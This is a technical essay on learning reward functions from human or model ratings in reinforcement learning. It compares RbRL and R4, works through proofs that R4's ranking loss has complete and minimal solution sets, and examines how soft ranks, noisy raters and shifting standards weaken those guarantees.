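The main human study had 20 participants with no prior knowledge of the environments. Seven trained Cheetah, seven trained the simulated swimming robot Swimmer, and six tried to teach Hopper a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds. The rating scale had only two classes, so a rating, like a comparison, conveyed at most one bit.

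RbRL did about as well as the preference-based method in Cheetah, and similarly or better in Swimmer. One participant's ratings in Cheetah led to a final reward below −10, while the others' usually led to more than 20. White and colleagues therefore also compared the three best participants in each environment, and RbRL consistently did better. This comparison is weak evidence because it selects participants by their results. Both methods also learned a backflip, for which there was no reward function to score the results. White and colleagues judged the best RbRL version closer to what they wanted.

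Participants gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Because each comparison involves two clips, they judged about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. They found rating less demanding and felt more successful at it, but liked the two methods equally.

### Unbalanced classes and unreliable labels

White and colleagues noted that rating classes of very different sizes could harm RbRL. Early in training, an agent does almost everything badly, so most ratings are "bad". In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem when they replaced the human rater with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that processes images and text.

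Their version normalises returns and sets boundaries separately in each training batch. If a batch contains only bad segments, the best of them still gets a normalised return of 1, as the best segment in a batch of successes would. Luu and colleagues found that the reward function then tended to predict the most common class for every segment. To correct this, they included every class in each batch and gave rare classes more weight in the loss.

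Gemini also made mistakes, so they replaced cross-entropy with the absolute error, which for one rating is

Σᵢ |μᵢ − Qᵢ(x)| = 2(1 − Q_c(x)),

where μᵢ is 1 for the rater's class c and 0 for the others. This loss never exceeds 2, whereas −log Q_c(x) grows without limit as Q_c(x) approaches zero, so a single wrong label can do less damage.

The change doesn't make the solution set complete. With fixed boundaries, both losses are lowest where the probability of the rater's class is highest, so minimizing either one moves each class to the same point as before. Luu and colleagues also omit k from the class-probability formula, which is equivalent to setting k = 1. Their loss, like cross-entropy, is then lowest when B ties with A or C in the small decision problem with recomputed boundaries.

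On three robot-arm tasks, replacing cross-entropy with the absolute error accounted for the largest part of the improvement over plain RbRL, and balancing the classes also helped. The results are averages of only three runs. Two classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where success is obvious, and three for opening a drawer, where the robot can partly succeed. Four classes were worse in both tasks, perhaps because Gemini's ratings were less consistent. A reward function that merges neutral behaviour with bad may be adequate when the agent only has to learn what success looks like.

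*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* leaves RbRL's reward learning unchanged but also uses the ratings to train the policy directly. A penalty pushes the agent away from behaviour rated below the top class, more strongly for the lowest classes. Average returns rose in 22 of 24 combinations of environment and number of classes. The largest gain, 226% for Quadruped with five classes, is doubtful. Its return of 742.05 ± 50.99 is identical to the one for Walker with four classes, which looks like a copying error. The penalty may help an agent whose reward function is poor, but it doesn't affect which reward functions minimise the reward-learning loss.

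### Adding a regression target

RbRL's cross-entropy loss takes the order of the classes into account, because all the class probabilities are derived from a single predicted return. With five equal intervals and k = 30, a trajectory rated 3 has a loss of about 1.5 if its predicted return lies in the middle of class 4, and about 5.3 if it lies in the middle of class 1. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) argues that cross-entropy ignores this order and penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 4 as much as mistaking it for a 1. That is true of a classifier with a separate output for each class, but not of RbRL.

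Their remedy is to train the reward function on two tasks at once. One is RbRL's classification. The other is regression, in which the predicted return should match a number computed from the rating. For a segment of L steps with rating y, the target is

log(1 + αLy),

with α set to 0.5. Like any squared-error fit to the ratings, regression on its own allows at most one set of returns.

The logarithm also introduces a bias. Because it rises more and more slowly, the target for neutral is always more than halfway from bad to good. With ratings 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the regression targets put B at 0.58 of the way from A to C for one-step segments and at 0.83 for segments of 50 steps. Under these targets, the safe action is always better at even odds. A rater with r₁ in mind would disagree, but could not change this result through the ratings.

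The combined loss has adjustable weights, which training learns along with the reward function:

L_CE / (2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + L_reg / (2λ₂²) + log λ₂.

L_CE is the cross-entropy, L_reg is the squared error of the regression, and a smaller λ gives its task more weight. Wu and colleagues describe this as letting the learner rely on whichever task it can fit more confidently. For given predictions, the best choice is λ₁² = L_CE and λ₂² = L_reg, which turns the total into

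1 + ½ log L_CE + ½ log L_reg.

If some reward function matches every regression target exactly, L_reg is zero and the total has no lower limit. The cross-entropy cannot reach zero for finite k, so the weights favour regression without bound. With error-free ratings and a flexible enough network, the combined method therefore tends towards the regression targets, with B above the midpoint. A real network usually leaves some error in both tasks, so the result is a compromise between them.

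Wu and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments with two to six classes, using 2,000 simulated ratings and ten runs for each setting. The method consistently outperformed plain RbRL. The learned weights also did better than equal weights or either task alone in nearly all settings. The few exceptions were in Walker and a pole-balancing task, and the differences in those cases were minimal.

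In all six environments, agents trained on the learned rewards outperformed agents trained on the environment's own reward when the number of classes was suitable. The ratings came from the environment's reward, so they cannot have contained a better description of the task. The learned reward was probably easier for agents to learn from, and this can be true of a reward function even if the gaps between its returns are wrong.

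## Ratings used only for their order: the proof of completeness and minimality

RbRL's loss pulls every class towards a particular level of return, so it can exclude the true reward function. R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL) uses only the order of the classes. Kharyal and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and proved that its solution set is complete and minimal.

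### Ranking one trajectory from each class

Number the rating classes from 0 for the worst to n − 1 for the best. R4 draws one trajectory at random from each class and computes the return of each under a candidate reward function. It then ranks the n returns, again from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest. If the candidate gets the order right, every trajectory's rank equals its rating. The loss is the mean squared difference between ranks and ratings, which Kharyal and colleagues call the ranking mean squared error, or rMSE:

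rMSE = (1/n) Σₖ (R̂(τₖ) − k)²,

where τₖ is the trajectory drawn from class k and R̂(τₖ) is its rank.

Suppose the rater in the small decision problem calls A bad, B neutral and C good, which gives them ratings of 0, 1 and 2. Under r₁ the returns are 0, 1 and 4, the ranks are 0, 1 and 2, and the loss is zero. A reward function with returns 1, 0 and 4 puts A above B, so the ranks are 1, 0 and 2 and the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. The table gives the loss for every possible order.

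| Order of returns, best first | Ranks of A, B, C | rMSE |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1, 0, 2 | 2/3 |
| B, C, A | 0, 2, 1 | 2/3 |
| A, C, B | 2, 0, 1 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1, 2, 0 | 2 |
| A, B, C | 2, 1, 0 | 8/3 |

The loss stays the same as long as the order does. Raising B's return from 1 to 3 turns r₁ into r₂ without changing any rank. Worse orders give a higher loss, and with three classes a complete reversal gives four times the loss of a swap of neighbours. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (2020), the source of R4's ranking procedure, notes that minimising the squared error between ranks is equivalent to maximising Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two orderings agree. If ρ is that correlation, the rMSE is (n² − 1)(1 − ρ)/6. For three classes this runs from 0 at ρ = 1 to 8/3 at ρ = −1.

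Like the pair-counting loss, exact ranks give gradient descent nothing to follow, so R4 trains with a smooth approximation to them.

### What the theorem assumes and states

The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. The rater has one fixed reward function in mind and makes no mistakes. Each class covers its own range of returns, and the rater puts every trajectory in the class whose range contains its return.
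2. The learner can represent the rater's reward function.
3. The ranking procedure produces exact ranks.

Kharyal and colleagues regard the first assumption as inherent in the problem and note that theoretical work on preferences often makes it too. This assumption rules out careless mistakes and raters who become stricter or more lenient over time. The third assumption is needed only because gradient descent requires smooth ranks. A gradient-free optimiser could use exact ranks.

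Definition 1 then describes the reward functions worth finding. Write c(τ) for the rating of a trajectory and Ĝ(τ) for its return under a candidate r̂. The set 𝓡 contains every r̂ in the hypothesis class for which

c(τ) < c(τ′) implies Ĝ(τ) < Ĝ(τ′)

for all rated trajectories τ and τ′. This is the consistent set.

The true reward function always minimises the rMSE (Proposition 1, first half). More generally, a reward function minimises the rMSE if and only if it belongs to 𝓡 (Theorem 1).

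### The proof

The objective to minimise is the average rMSE over all possible draws of one trajectory from each class. The returns of the true reward function, r\*, rise with the ratings, so in any draw the exact ranks match the ratings and the loss is zero. Squared errors cannot be negative, and the learner can represent r\*, so r\* minimises the average, and the minimum is zero. This proves the first half of Proposition 1.

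Completeness follows by the same reasoning. For any consistent reward function and any draw, the returns rise from class to class, so the ranks are 0, 1, …, n − 1 and the loss is zero. Because this holds for every draw, the average loss is also zero, so the function is in the solution set.

For minimality, take a reward function that minimises the average loss. Its average loss is zero, and losses are non-negative, so its loss is zero on every draw. Now pick any two trajectories with different ratings. They come from different classes, so some draw contains both. In that draw every rank equals the corresponding rating, so the trajectory with the lower rating has the lower rank and therefore the lower return. Since the two trajectories were arbitrary, the function agrees with all the ratings.

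The printed proof picks one trajectory from each class "without loss of generality", but the argument for minimality works only if it covers all draws. Suppose there are two bad trajectories, A₁ and A₂, and one trajectory in each of the other two classes, B and C. A reward function that puts A₁ below B but A₂ between B and C has zero loss on the draw A₁, B, C and a loss of 2/3 on the draw A₂, B, C. Its average loss is 1/3, so it is not a minimiser, but a learner that saw only the first draw could not rule it out.

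The step from ranks back to returns also depends on how the procedure handles ties. If trajectories with equal returns but different ratings share a rank, that rank cannot match both ratings, so the loss is positive. R4's smooth ranking gives equal returns the same rank. If a program instead broke ties by list position and listed each draw from the worst class to the best, a reward function that was zero everywhere would produce the ranks 0, 1, …, n − 1 and get a perfect score.

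The second assumption is slightly stronger than necessary. The proof uses it only to show that some representable reward function has zero loss, and any consistent function would suffice. A learner that cannot represent r\* may still have a complete and minimal solution set, although the set will not contain r\*.

### A weighted count of misordered pairs

A short calculation shows how the rMSE relates to the loss that counts misordered pairs. Suppose that no returns tie. The ranks in a draw are then the numbers from 0 to n − 1 in some order, so their squares have the same sum as the squares of the ratings. Expanding the squared errors gives a total of

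2 [Σₖ k² − Σₖ k R̂(τₖ)].

A trajectory's rank is the number of others in the draw that it beats. The second sum therefore adds up, over all pairs in the draw, the rating of whichever trajectory has the higher return. If every pair is in the right order, this equals the first sum. A misordered pair from classes k and l, with k below l, contributes k where it should contribute l, which adds 2(l − k) to the total. Averaging over all draws gives

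average rMSE = (2/n) Σ (l − k) pₖₗ,

where the sum covers all pairs of classes with k < l, and pₖₗ is the share of trajectory pairs from those two classes that the reward function puts in the wrong order.

With exact ranks, the average rMSE is therefore a weighted count of misordered pairs. With three classes, placing a bad trajectory above a good one adds twice as much to the count as placing it above a neutral one. The count is zero exactly when no pair is in the wrong order, which gives a second proof of Theorem 1 for the case without ties.

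If some reward function fits all the ratings, any choice of positive weights gives the same solution set.

### The same set described by class boundaries

Unlike RbRL, the rMSE does not need boundaries between classes, but the consistent set is still exactly the set of reward functions for which some boundaries fit the ratings.

If a reward function is consistent, the highest return in each class is lower than the lowest return in the next class, so a boundary fits between them. *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, 1999) places it halfway between the two closest trajectories of neighbouring classes. (Ordinal regression means predicting ordered labels.) Conversely, if boundaries separate the classes, then for any two classes some boundary is above every return in the lower class and at or below every return in the higher class. The reward function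 is therefore consistent.

This equivalence explains why completeness matters. For every function in the consistent set, there could be a rater who had that function in mind, used those boundaries and gave exactly the ratings in the data, and the data cannot distinguish this rater from the real one. Kharyal and colleagues therefore remark that no other objective can shrink the solution set without further assumptions, since doing so would risk excluding the true reward function.

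Further assumptions can be reasonable. If the rater in the small decision problem had agreed to call an outcome neutral only when its return fell in the middle third of the range from A to C, then m would have to be between 1/3 and 2/3, which would exclude r₁ and r₂.

### How many pairs the ratings order

One hundred trajectories form 4,950 pairs. If a rater divides them into four classes of 25, there are six pairs of classes, each with 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of trajectories. The ratings therefore order 3,750 pairs. They do not constrain the order of the other 1,200 pairs, 300 within each class.

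Of the 3,750 constraints, the 1,875 that compare neighbouring classes imply the rest, because a return below everything in class 1 is also below everything in class 2. To check a given reward function, it is enough to compare the highest return below each of the three class boundaries with the lowest return above it.

| Division of 100 trajectories | Ordered pairs | Free pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 classes of 50 | 2,500 | 2,450 |
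| 4 classes of 25 | 3,750 | 1,200 |
| 10 classes of 10 | 4,500 | 450 |
| 20 classes of 5 | 4,750 | 200 |
| 4 classes of 85, 5, 5 and 5 | 1,350 | 3,600 |

The last row shows the effect of uneven classes, which also occur in practice. In Kharyal and colleagues' user study, participants chose their own scales of 4 to 12 classes, and some put only one trajectory in a class. A large class of bad trajectories leaves most pairs unconstrained, although the theorem still holds.

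The proof covers all 25⁴ = 390,625 possible draws from four classes of 25, but fewer are enough. Each draw contains six pairs, so including all 3,750 pairs takes at least 625 draws. R4 makes 64 draws for each update of the reward function, because a single draw can give a misleading gradient. One update examines at most 384 pairs, so zero loss in that update doesn't show that the function is consistent. A whole training run covers far more. For Reacher, a simulated robot arm, Kharyal and colleagues used 15,000 updates, which would include each pair about 1,500 times.

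### What remains open

Kharyal and colleagues summarise the guarantee for a general audience as "no valid solution is missed or wrongly included". A valid solution is one that agrees with the ratings. In the small decision problem, r₁ and r₂ are both valid, so a learner with zero loss can still recommend the wrong action.

Like RbRL, the rMSE also does not use absolute quality, so it discards a rater's report that two trajectories are both poor. A rater who uses the labels bad, neutral and good supplies the same numbers (0, 1 and 2) as one who uses good, very good and excellent. If a rater finds everything bad, they use only one class, and every reward function fits the ratings.

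This matters when it is unclear whether an agent should prolong an episode. In the Hopper study, clips lasted up to 200 steps but ended early if the robot fell, and longer clips usually showed better behaviour. Subtracting a large constant from the reward for every step would rank long clips below short ones, so ratings that place the long clips higher rule that out. But if no clip is rated below a shorter one, adding a large constant to every step remains consistent with all the ratings, because it raises longer clips more and clips of equal length by the same amount. A reward function that mostly rewards the robot for staying upright would then fit the ratings as well as one that rewards it for hopping forward.

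The order within each class is also undetermined. Kharyal and colleagues list this freedom as an advantage over RbRL, but the rMSE doesn't specify which return in a class should be higher. This matters most in the top class, because as an agent improves, the rater would call more of its behaviour good, and the learned reward function must then rank trajectories that the ratings never ordered. When R4 collects ratings during training, it can add a new class for trajectories beyond the current range and merge old classes at the bottom, which shifts the distinctions to where the agent needs them. Merging the two lowest of four equal classes would lose 625 of the 3,750 ordered pairs.

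### When varied trajectories narrow the set

Ratings are sometimes more informative than they are in the small decision problem, where each trajectory contains only one outcome. If trajectories combine outcomes in different amounts, the boundary between two classes can reveal cardinal information.

Suppose that the return is a weighted sum of features, G(τ) = w·φ(τ), where φ(τ) lists the trajectory's features and w their weights. An ordered pair with τ rated below τ′ then requires

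w·[φ(τ′) − φ(τ)] > 0.

Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change whether this inequality holds, so only the direction of w matters. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes how each answer to a comparison cuts the space of weights along a plane through the origin, so that the remaining weights form a cone. Ratings produce the same kind of cut, and each new rating can add many of them.

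In the example, the agent collects an amount x of one good and an amount y of another, for a return of w₁x + w₂y. It collects nothing in outcome A, one unit of the first good in B, and one unit of the second in C, so m is w₁/w₂. The weights w₁ and w₂ are 1 and 4 under r₁, and 3 and 4 under r₂.

A rater who has r₁ in mind and calls a return of at least 2 good gives these four ratings:

| Amount of first good | Amount of second good | Return under r₁ | Rating |
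|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | bad |
| 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 | good |
| 0 | 0.475 | 1.9 | bad |
| 0 | 0.525 | 2.1 | good |

The first trajectory must have a lower return than the last, so 1.9w₁ < 0.525w₂. The third must have a lower return than the second, so 0.475w₂ < 2.1w₁. Together, these inequalities mean m is between 0.226 and 0.276. Two classes with no errors are therefore enough to exclude r₂ and settle the choice at even odds. If the four trajectories had returns within 1% of the boundary instead of 5%, m would have to be between 0.245 and 0.255.

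In general, the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space, and the weight vector is perpendicular to it. If trajectories lie close to the boundary on both sides and all along its length, any other weights consistent with the ratings must have almost the same boundary, and therefore almost the same direction. The direction also determines the order of trajectories within each class.

Econometricians have studied a noisy version of this model, in which a yes or no depends on whether a weighted sum plus an error passes a threshold. *Using SVM to Estimate and Predict Binary Choice Models* (2026) gives conditions, adapted from work by Manski and Horowitz, under which such answers determine the weights up to a positive factor. Among other things, one feature with a nonzero weight must be able to take any value, whatever the values of the other features, and the features together must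 not be confined to a smaller subspace. No finite dataset meets these conditions exactly, but they indicate what kind of variety to look for in the data.

The ratings do not determine the positive factor because R4 does not fix the boundaries. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) examines the same problem in signal processing. A vector's length cannot be recovered from the signs of weighted sums alone, but it can be if known nonzero offsets are added to the sums before taking the signs. If the learner knew that the boundary in the example was exactly 2, the four ratings would put w₁ between 0.95 and 1.06 and w₂ between 3.8 and 4.22, but an agent does not need this extra precision.

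Linearity holds in any environment with finitely many possible steps, because any return there is a weighted sum of discounted step counts, with the steps' rewards as weights. The original decision problem is also linear, but it has no trajectories that mix B with C or contain fractions of them. Its ratings therefore determine only the order of A, B and C, however many the rater gives.

### Is it the first guarantee of its kind?

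Kharyal and colleagues describe the rMSE as the first objective for rating-based reinforcement learning with provable minimality and completeness. This seems fair as a claim about reinforcement learning, since the property fails for RbRL, the method closest to theirs, but the underlying mathematics is older.

Herbrich and colleagues showed in 1999 that learning ordered labels reduces to classifying pairs of objects. The number of pairs in the wrong order equals, up to a constant factor, the error of a classifier that predicts which object in each pair has the higher label. They state that a linear score orders a pair correctly exactly when it satisfies that pair's inequality. A linear score therefore has zero error exactly when it satisfies all the inequalities, which is Theorem 1 for objects instead of trajectories. They did not use the words "complete" and "minimal", and their algorithm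 then selects a single solution with a wide margin between the classes.

Waegeman, De Baets and Boullart (2008), in *ROC analysis in ordinal regression learning*, use the same draw as R4. They take one object from each class and check whether the scores rise with the labels. Their measure is the share of such draws in the correct order, and it reaches 1 exactly when the scoring function is consistent. They used it to evaluate finished models and also to fit one. In an experiment on house prices divided into five classes, it was one of six objectives in a random search for the weights of a linear model. The search needed no gradients, so it could use exact ranks.

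Drawing at random also has a precedent. The number of possible draws grows so quickly with the size of the dataset that averaging over all of them soon becomes impractical. Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2015), in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*, treat Waegeman and colleagues' measure as one of several objectives with this problem. They prove that with a random sample of about as many draws as there are data points, learning still improves with more data at the usual rate. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* had already trained models on the squared error between true ranks and smooth predicted ones.

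These objectives have the same solutions when some function fits all the labels, but not otherwise. *A review on instance ranking problems in statistical learning* (Werner, 2019) repeats the criticism that Waegeman and colleagues' measure treats a draw with one swap and a completely reversed draw as equally wrong. The rMSE distinguishes them. Waegeman and colleagues found a different weakness of plain pair counting in their house-price experiment. The two largest classes formed more than 15,000 pairs and the two smallest only 640, so the models that did best on this count favoured the large classes. In the rMSE, the weight of two classes depends on the distance between their ratings, not on their size.

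R4 is also not the first method for learning from ratings to have a theoretical guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) studies an agent that receives one categorical score for each episode and knows the environment's transition probabilities. It proves that the agent's total regret, the reward it loses by not acting optimally from the start, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Unlike Theorem 1, this result guarantees something about the agent's behaviour and depends on a specific model of how scores arise.

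### Why the theorem does not favour ratings over comparisons

Comparisons can have a complete and minimal objective too. Applying the rMSE to a single comparison, with the losing trajectory as class 0 and the winner as class 1, gives a loss of 0 if the predicted order is right and (1 + 1)/2 = 1 if it is wrong. The sum over a set of comparisons is the pair-counting loss, whose solution set is complete and minimal for error-free comparisons. The logistic loss has no minimiser on such data, but this is due to the loss rather than the comparisons, since it would also have none on the 3,750 pairs that ratings imply.

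Collecting those 3,750 pairs as separate comparisons would give the same consistent set as the ratings, but it would take more answers. A rating in one of four classes conveys at most two bits, so a hundred ratings convey at most 200 bits. A comparison without ties conveys at most one bit, and sorting a hundred trajectories into the same four classes of 25 can take 190 comparisons or more, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. A rater who can judge trajectories one at a time therefore gives more information per answer when there are more than two classes.

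Comparisons can also order trajectories within the same class. Guaranteeing a complete ranking of the hundred trajectories would take at least about 525 comparisons, and that ranking would order the 1,200 pairs that the ratings leave unordered. A person can choose which pairs to compare, for instance the 300 pairs within the top class. More ratings on the same four-class scale could order those pairs only indirectly, through new trajectories and a reward function with enough structure, as in the example with two goods.

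## What happens to that proof with approximate ranks, noisy raters and real data

Theorem 1 assumes exact ranks and a rater who makes no mistakes, but in practice R4 trains with approximate ranks and human raters make mistakes.

### How soft ranks work

Exact ranks have no useful gradient for gradient descent, so R4 uses soft ranks, which change gradually with the returns. It computes them with the procedure in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*. Three trajectories have six possible lists of ranks, the permutations of 0, 1 and 2. Plotted as points in space, these lists are the corners of a flat hexagon. The procedure divides the three returns by a positive number, the regularisation strength, and finds the point in the hexagon closest to the result. The coordinates of that point are the soft ranks. With more trajectories, the shape, called the permutahedron, has more corners and dimensions.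 *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026), a software library, offers this method as one of several for soft ranking.

Soft ranks never reverse the order of the returns. An appendix to *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* proves that they are exact whenever the strength is no larger than the smallest gap between neighbouring values. They are exact only then, because the closest point is a corner only if every gap is at least as large as the strength. The paper's code page, *fast soft sort*, has an example with the values 5, 1 and 2, whose smallest gap is 1. At strength 1 the ranks (counted from 1) are exactly 3, 1 and 2. At strength 2 they are 3, 1.25 and 1.75.

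If only two neighbouring returns are too close together and all the others are far away, the soft ranks of those two are centred on their average rank and differ by the gap between their returns divided by the strength. Halving every return under r₁ gives returns of 0, 0.5 and 2. At strength 1, A and B have an average rank of 0.5 and a gap of 0.5, so their soft ranks are 0.25 and 0.75. C keeps its exact rank of 2.

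| Reward function | Returns of A, B, C | Soft ranks at strength 1 | rMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| r₁ halved | 0, 0.5, 2 | 0.25, 0.75, 2 | 0.042 |
| r₁ divided by 4 | 0, 0.25, 1 | 0.58, 0.83, 1.58 | 0.181 |
| A and B tied | 0, 0, 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.167 |
| A above B | 2, 0, 4 | 1, 0, 2 | 0.667 |

The first three functions put the outcomes in the right order and lead to the same actions, but only r₁ has zero loss. Theorem 1 is therefore false as stated for soft ranks of a fixed strength.

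A slightly weaker result still holds. The loss averaged over all draws is zero exactly when every trajectory's return exceeds every return in the rating class below by at least the strength, and every function that meets this condition is consistent with the ratings. On a finite dataset, any consistent function has a smallest gap between classes, so multiplying it by a large enough number makes every gap at least the strength. If the hypothesis class is closed under positive scaling, the solution set is minimal, and complete except for scale. As with the margin loss for comparisons, leaving out the other functions does no harm, because each is a rescaling of one in the set.

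### Where R4 restricts the scale

Kharyal and colleagues use strength 1 in their experiments. They train online, with the rater giving feedback while the agent learns, and two features of this training interfere with scaling.

One is the network's output, which always lies between −1 and 1. With 50-step clips and a discount factor of 0.99, returns must therefore lie between about −39.5 and 39.5. If a reward function's smallest gap between neighbouring classes is less than about 1/79 of its range, no multiple of it can reach zero loss. Few plausible reward functions have a gap that small.

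The other is a penalty on large rewards, which matters more. Suppose the learner minimises the rMSE plus β times the average squared return. Many sets of returns can produce the same soft ranks, and at strength 1 the smallest of them are the soft ranks themselves minus their average. The penalty selects these, so in the small decision problem the combined objective has a single minimiser, with returns of

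−1/(1 + β), 0 and 1/(1 + β)

for A, B and C. B is exactly halfway for every positive β, and the two actions tie. The penalty therefore brings back the equal spacing that RbRL imposed and excludes both r₁ and r₂. In a robot task the effect would be less clear-cut, because one network scores many overlapping situations, but the objective no longer treats all consistent functions alike. The coefficients in the online experiments were small, 0.005 for the simulated humanoid and 0.01 elsewhere. A small β makes the preference for equal spacing weak, but does not move the minimum away from m = 1/2.

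Even without a penalty, the starting point can have a similar effect. If the three returns are free parameters that all start at zero, gradient descent at strength 1 moves them in a straight line to −1, 0 and 1. If they start at r₁, the loss is already zero and they stay there.

### Exact ranks give no gradient

Kharyal and colleagues argue that exact ranks are achievable in practice. They ranked ten lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 100 at strength 0.065, and all the printed ranks are whole numbers. Ranks are exact when the smallest gap in a list exceeds the strength. By our calculation, random lists like these meet that condition about 94% of the time at strength 0.065, but only about 39% of the time at strength 1, which was used in training.

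A lower strength is not always better, because soft ranks stop changing wherever they are exact. The last function in the table puts A above B by a wide margin. Its ranks are wrong but exact, so its gradient is zero and an optimiser that adjusted the returns directly would get stuck there. Assuming exact ranks therefore conflicts with the reason for using soft ones. During training, ranks can be exact once the order is right, but they must be inexact wherever the loss has to correct a mistake.

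Kharyal and colleagues also varied the strength on the inverted double pendulum, a task in which a cart balances two linked poles. At strengths between 0.065 and 1, 83% of runs learned a successful policy. The method evidently works over a wide range of strengths, including values at which the theorem's assumption often fails.

### A theorem for bounded ranking errors

Theorem 2 replaces exact ranks with a weaker assumption, that no soft rank differs from the true rank by more than ε, whatever the returns. It also relaxes the solution set, admitting every reward function with an rMSE of at most ε². For n classes, the theorem states that this set still equals the consistent set if ε is below

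(√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2) = √2/(√n + √2).

Take one draw. If a reward function orders it correctly, every soft rank is within ε of the rating, so the rMSE is at most ε². If the order is wrong, at least two true ranks differ from the ratings by 1 or more. Their soft ranks then miss by at least 1 − ε, and the rMSE is at least 2(1 − ε)²/n. The two cases stay apart when

2(1 − ε)²/n > ε²,

and solving for ε gives the bound.

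The algebra is right for a single draw, but R4 averages the loss over many draws, and the definition of the relaxed set doesn't account for this. Suppose a share p of the draws is in the wrong order and all the others have zero loss. The average may then be as low as 2p(1 − ε)²/n, and to keep the function out, ε must be below

√(2p)/(√n + √(2p)).

With 25 trajectories in each class, a single misordered pair from two neighbouring classes appears in one in 625 draws. R4 averages 64 draws per update.

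| Rating classes | Bound on ε, single draw | One wrong draw in 64 | One wrong draw in 625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.449 | 0.093 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.414 | 0.081 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.309 | 0.053 | 0.018 |

With four classes, the tolerable error falls from 0.414 to 0.028. Above 0.028, the relaxed set can contain functions that contradict a rating. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because an average of non-negative losses is zero only if each loss is zero. Theorem 2 could avoid it too by requiring a loss of at most ε² on every draw instead of on average.

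Even with that repair, no differentiable ranking procedure satisfies the assumption. Suppose A's return rises smoothly past B's while C's stays far above both. A's true rank jumps from 0 to 1 at the crossing. A differentiable procedure is continuous, so A's soft rank there would have to be within ε of both 0 and 1, which requires ε to be at least 0.5. The theorem's bound on ε is below 0.5 for every number of classes it covers.

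In the table of soft ranks, the function that ties A and B contradicts the ratings but has a loss of 0.167, lower than the 0.181 of r₁ divided by 4, which agrees with them. This matters for R4 because any loss cutoff that admits r₁ divided by 4 also admits the tied function. Of the two ways to adapt the proof to soft ranks, the result about zero loss and scaling is more useful because R4's procedure satisfies its conditions when the scale is unrestricted.

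### Ratings that are wrong at random

In an appendix, Kharyal and colleagues drop the assumption of a faultless rater. A trajectory now has a true class, and its observed rating c is random, with probabilities that depend on the true class. If μ is the average rating the trajectory would get, the expected squared error of a rank R̂ is

(R̂ − μ)² + Var(c).

The variance does not depend on the reward function, so the loss is lowest when the rank equals the average rating. Kharyal and colleagues conclude that the rMSE recovers the true order as long as better classes get higher average ratings, even if individual ratings are often wrong.

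Exact ranks in a draw must be 0, 1, 2 and so on, so they usually cannot equal the average ratings. The conclusion about order still holds for a fixed draw with exact ranks. Expanding the squares shows that the expected loss is lowest when the ranks follow the order of the average ratings, with the highest rank going to the trajectory with the highest average.

But averaging ratings helps little if each clip gets only one. Suppose a rater mistakenly swaps the labels of A and B, so that A is rated neutral and B bad. Theorem 1 still applies to the wrong ratings, so every minimiser puts A above B, and the true reward function is not among them. Errors can cancel only if the data contain many similar clips and the reward function is too simple to fit each one separately. R4's smaller networks, which have a single hidden layer of ten units, may well be that simple.

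### Sampling by observed class

The noise analysis also sets aside how R4 selects its trajectories. Each draw takes one from every observed class, so a clip in a small class turns up more often than a clip in a large one. Suppose a rater sees 50 bad clips, 900 neutral ones and 50 good ones, and makes these mistakes:

| True class | Rated bad | Rated neutral | Rated good | Average rating | Average weighted as in R4's draws |
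|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 720 | 180 | 1.2 | 1.45 |
| Good | 10 | 0 | 40 | 1.6 | 1.04 |

The average ratings are in the right order, so the analysis predicts success. But the observed bad class has 60 clips and the observed good class has 220, so ten good clips in the bad class carry almost as much weight (17%) as forty in the good class (18%).

With exact ranks and no ties, the averaged rMSE is lowest when trajectories are in order of their weighted averages, which here puts neutral clips above good ones. The weighted count of misordered pairs from the previous section confirms this, since comparisons between neutral and good clips add 0.18 to the count if the neutral clips rank higher and 0.44 if the good ones do.

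A stricter condition prevents this for any class sizes. For every two labels, the odds of getting the higher one instead of the lower must be greater for better trajectories. Sampling by class multiplies these odds by the same factor for all trajectories, so it cannot change which odds are greater. The raters in the example violate the condition because they sometimes call good clips bad but never call neutral clips bad. A rater might make this mistake when a good clip shows an unusual but effective technique.

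Classes of equal size also remove the problem. Kharyal and colleagues used them in their offline simulations, where all the ratings come before training, but their human raters produced classes of very unequal size.

### Standards that change

Random errors may cancel out, but the errors of a rater whose standards rise as the agent improves do not. Suppose the rater rates an early clip with a return of 1 as good and a later clip with a return of 3 as neutral. R4 must then rank the first clip above the second. More ratings of the same kind repeat the mistake, because weak clips come mostly from the lenient period and strong clips from the strict one.

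Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, argue that this happens when people watch an agent learn, because they first reward any sensible attempt and later expect results. They examined feedback from 50 people on three visual tasks and found that similar clips often got very different scores. Their plots do not show when each score was given, so the pattern could also come from random inconsistency. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) gives better evidence of gradual change, though for moral questions about patients, not robot clips. It analysed 404 people who answered repeated questions in at least three sessions. The models of their preferences differed more the more time passed between sessions, which constant random error would not explain.

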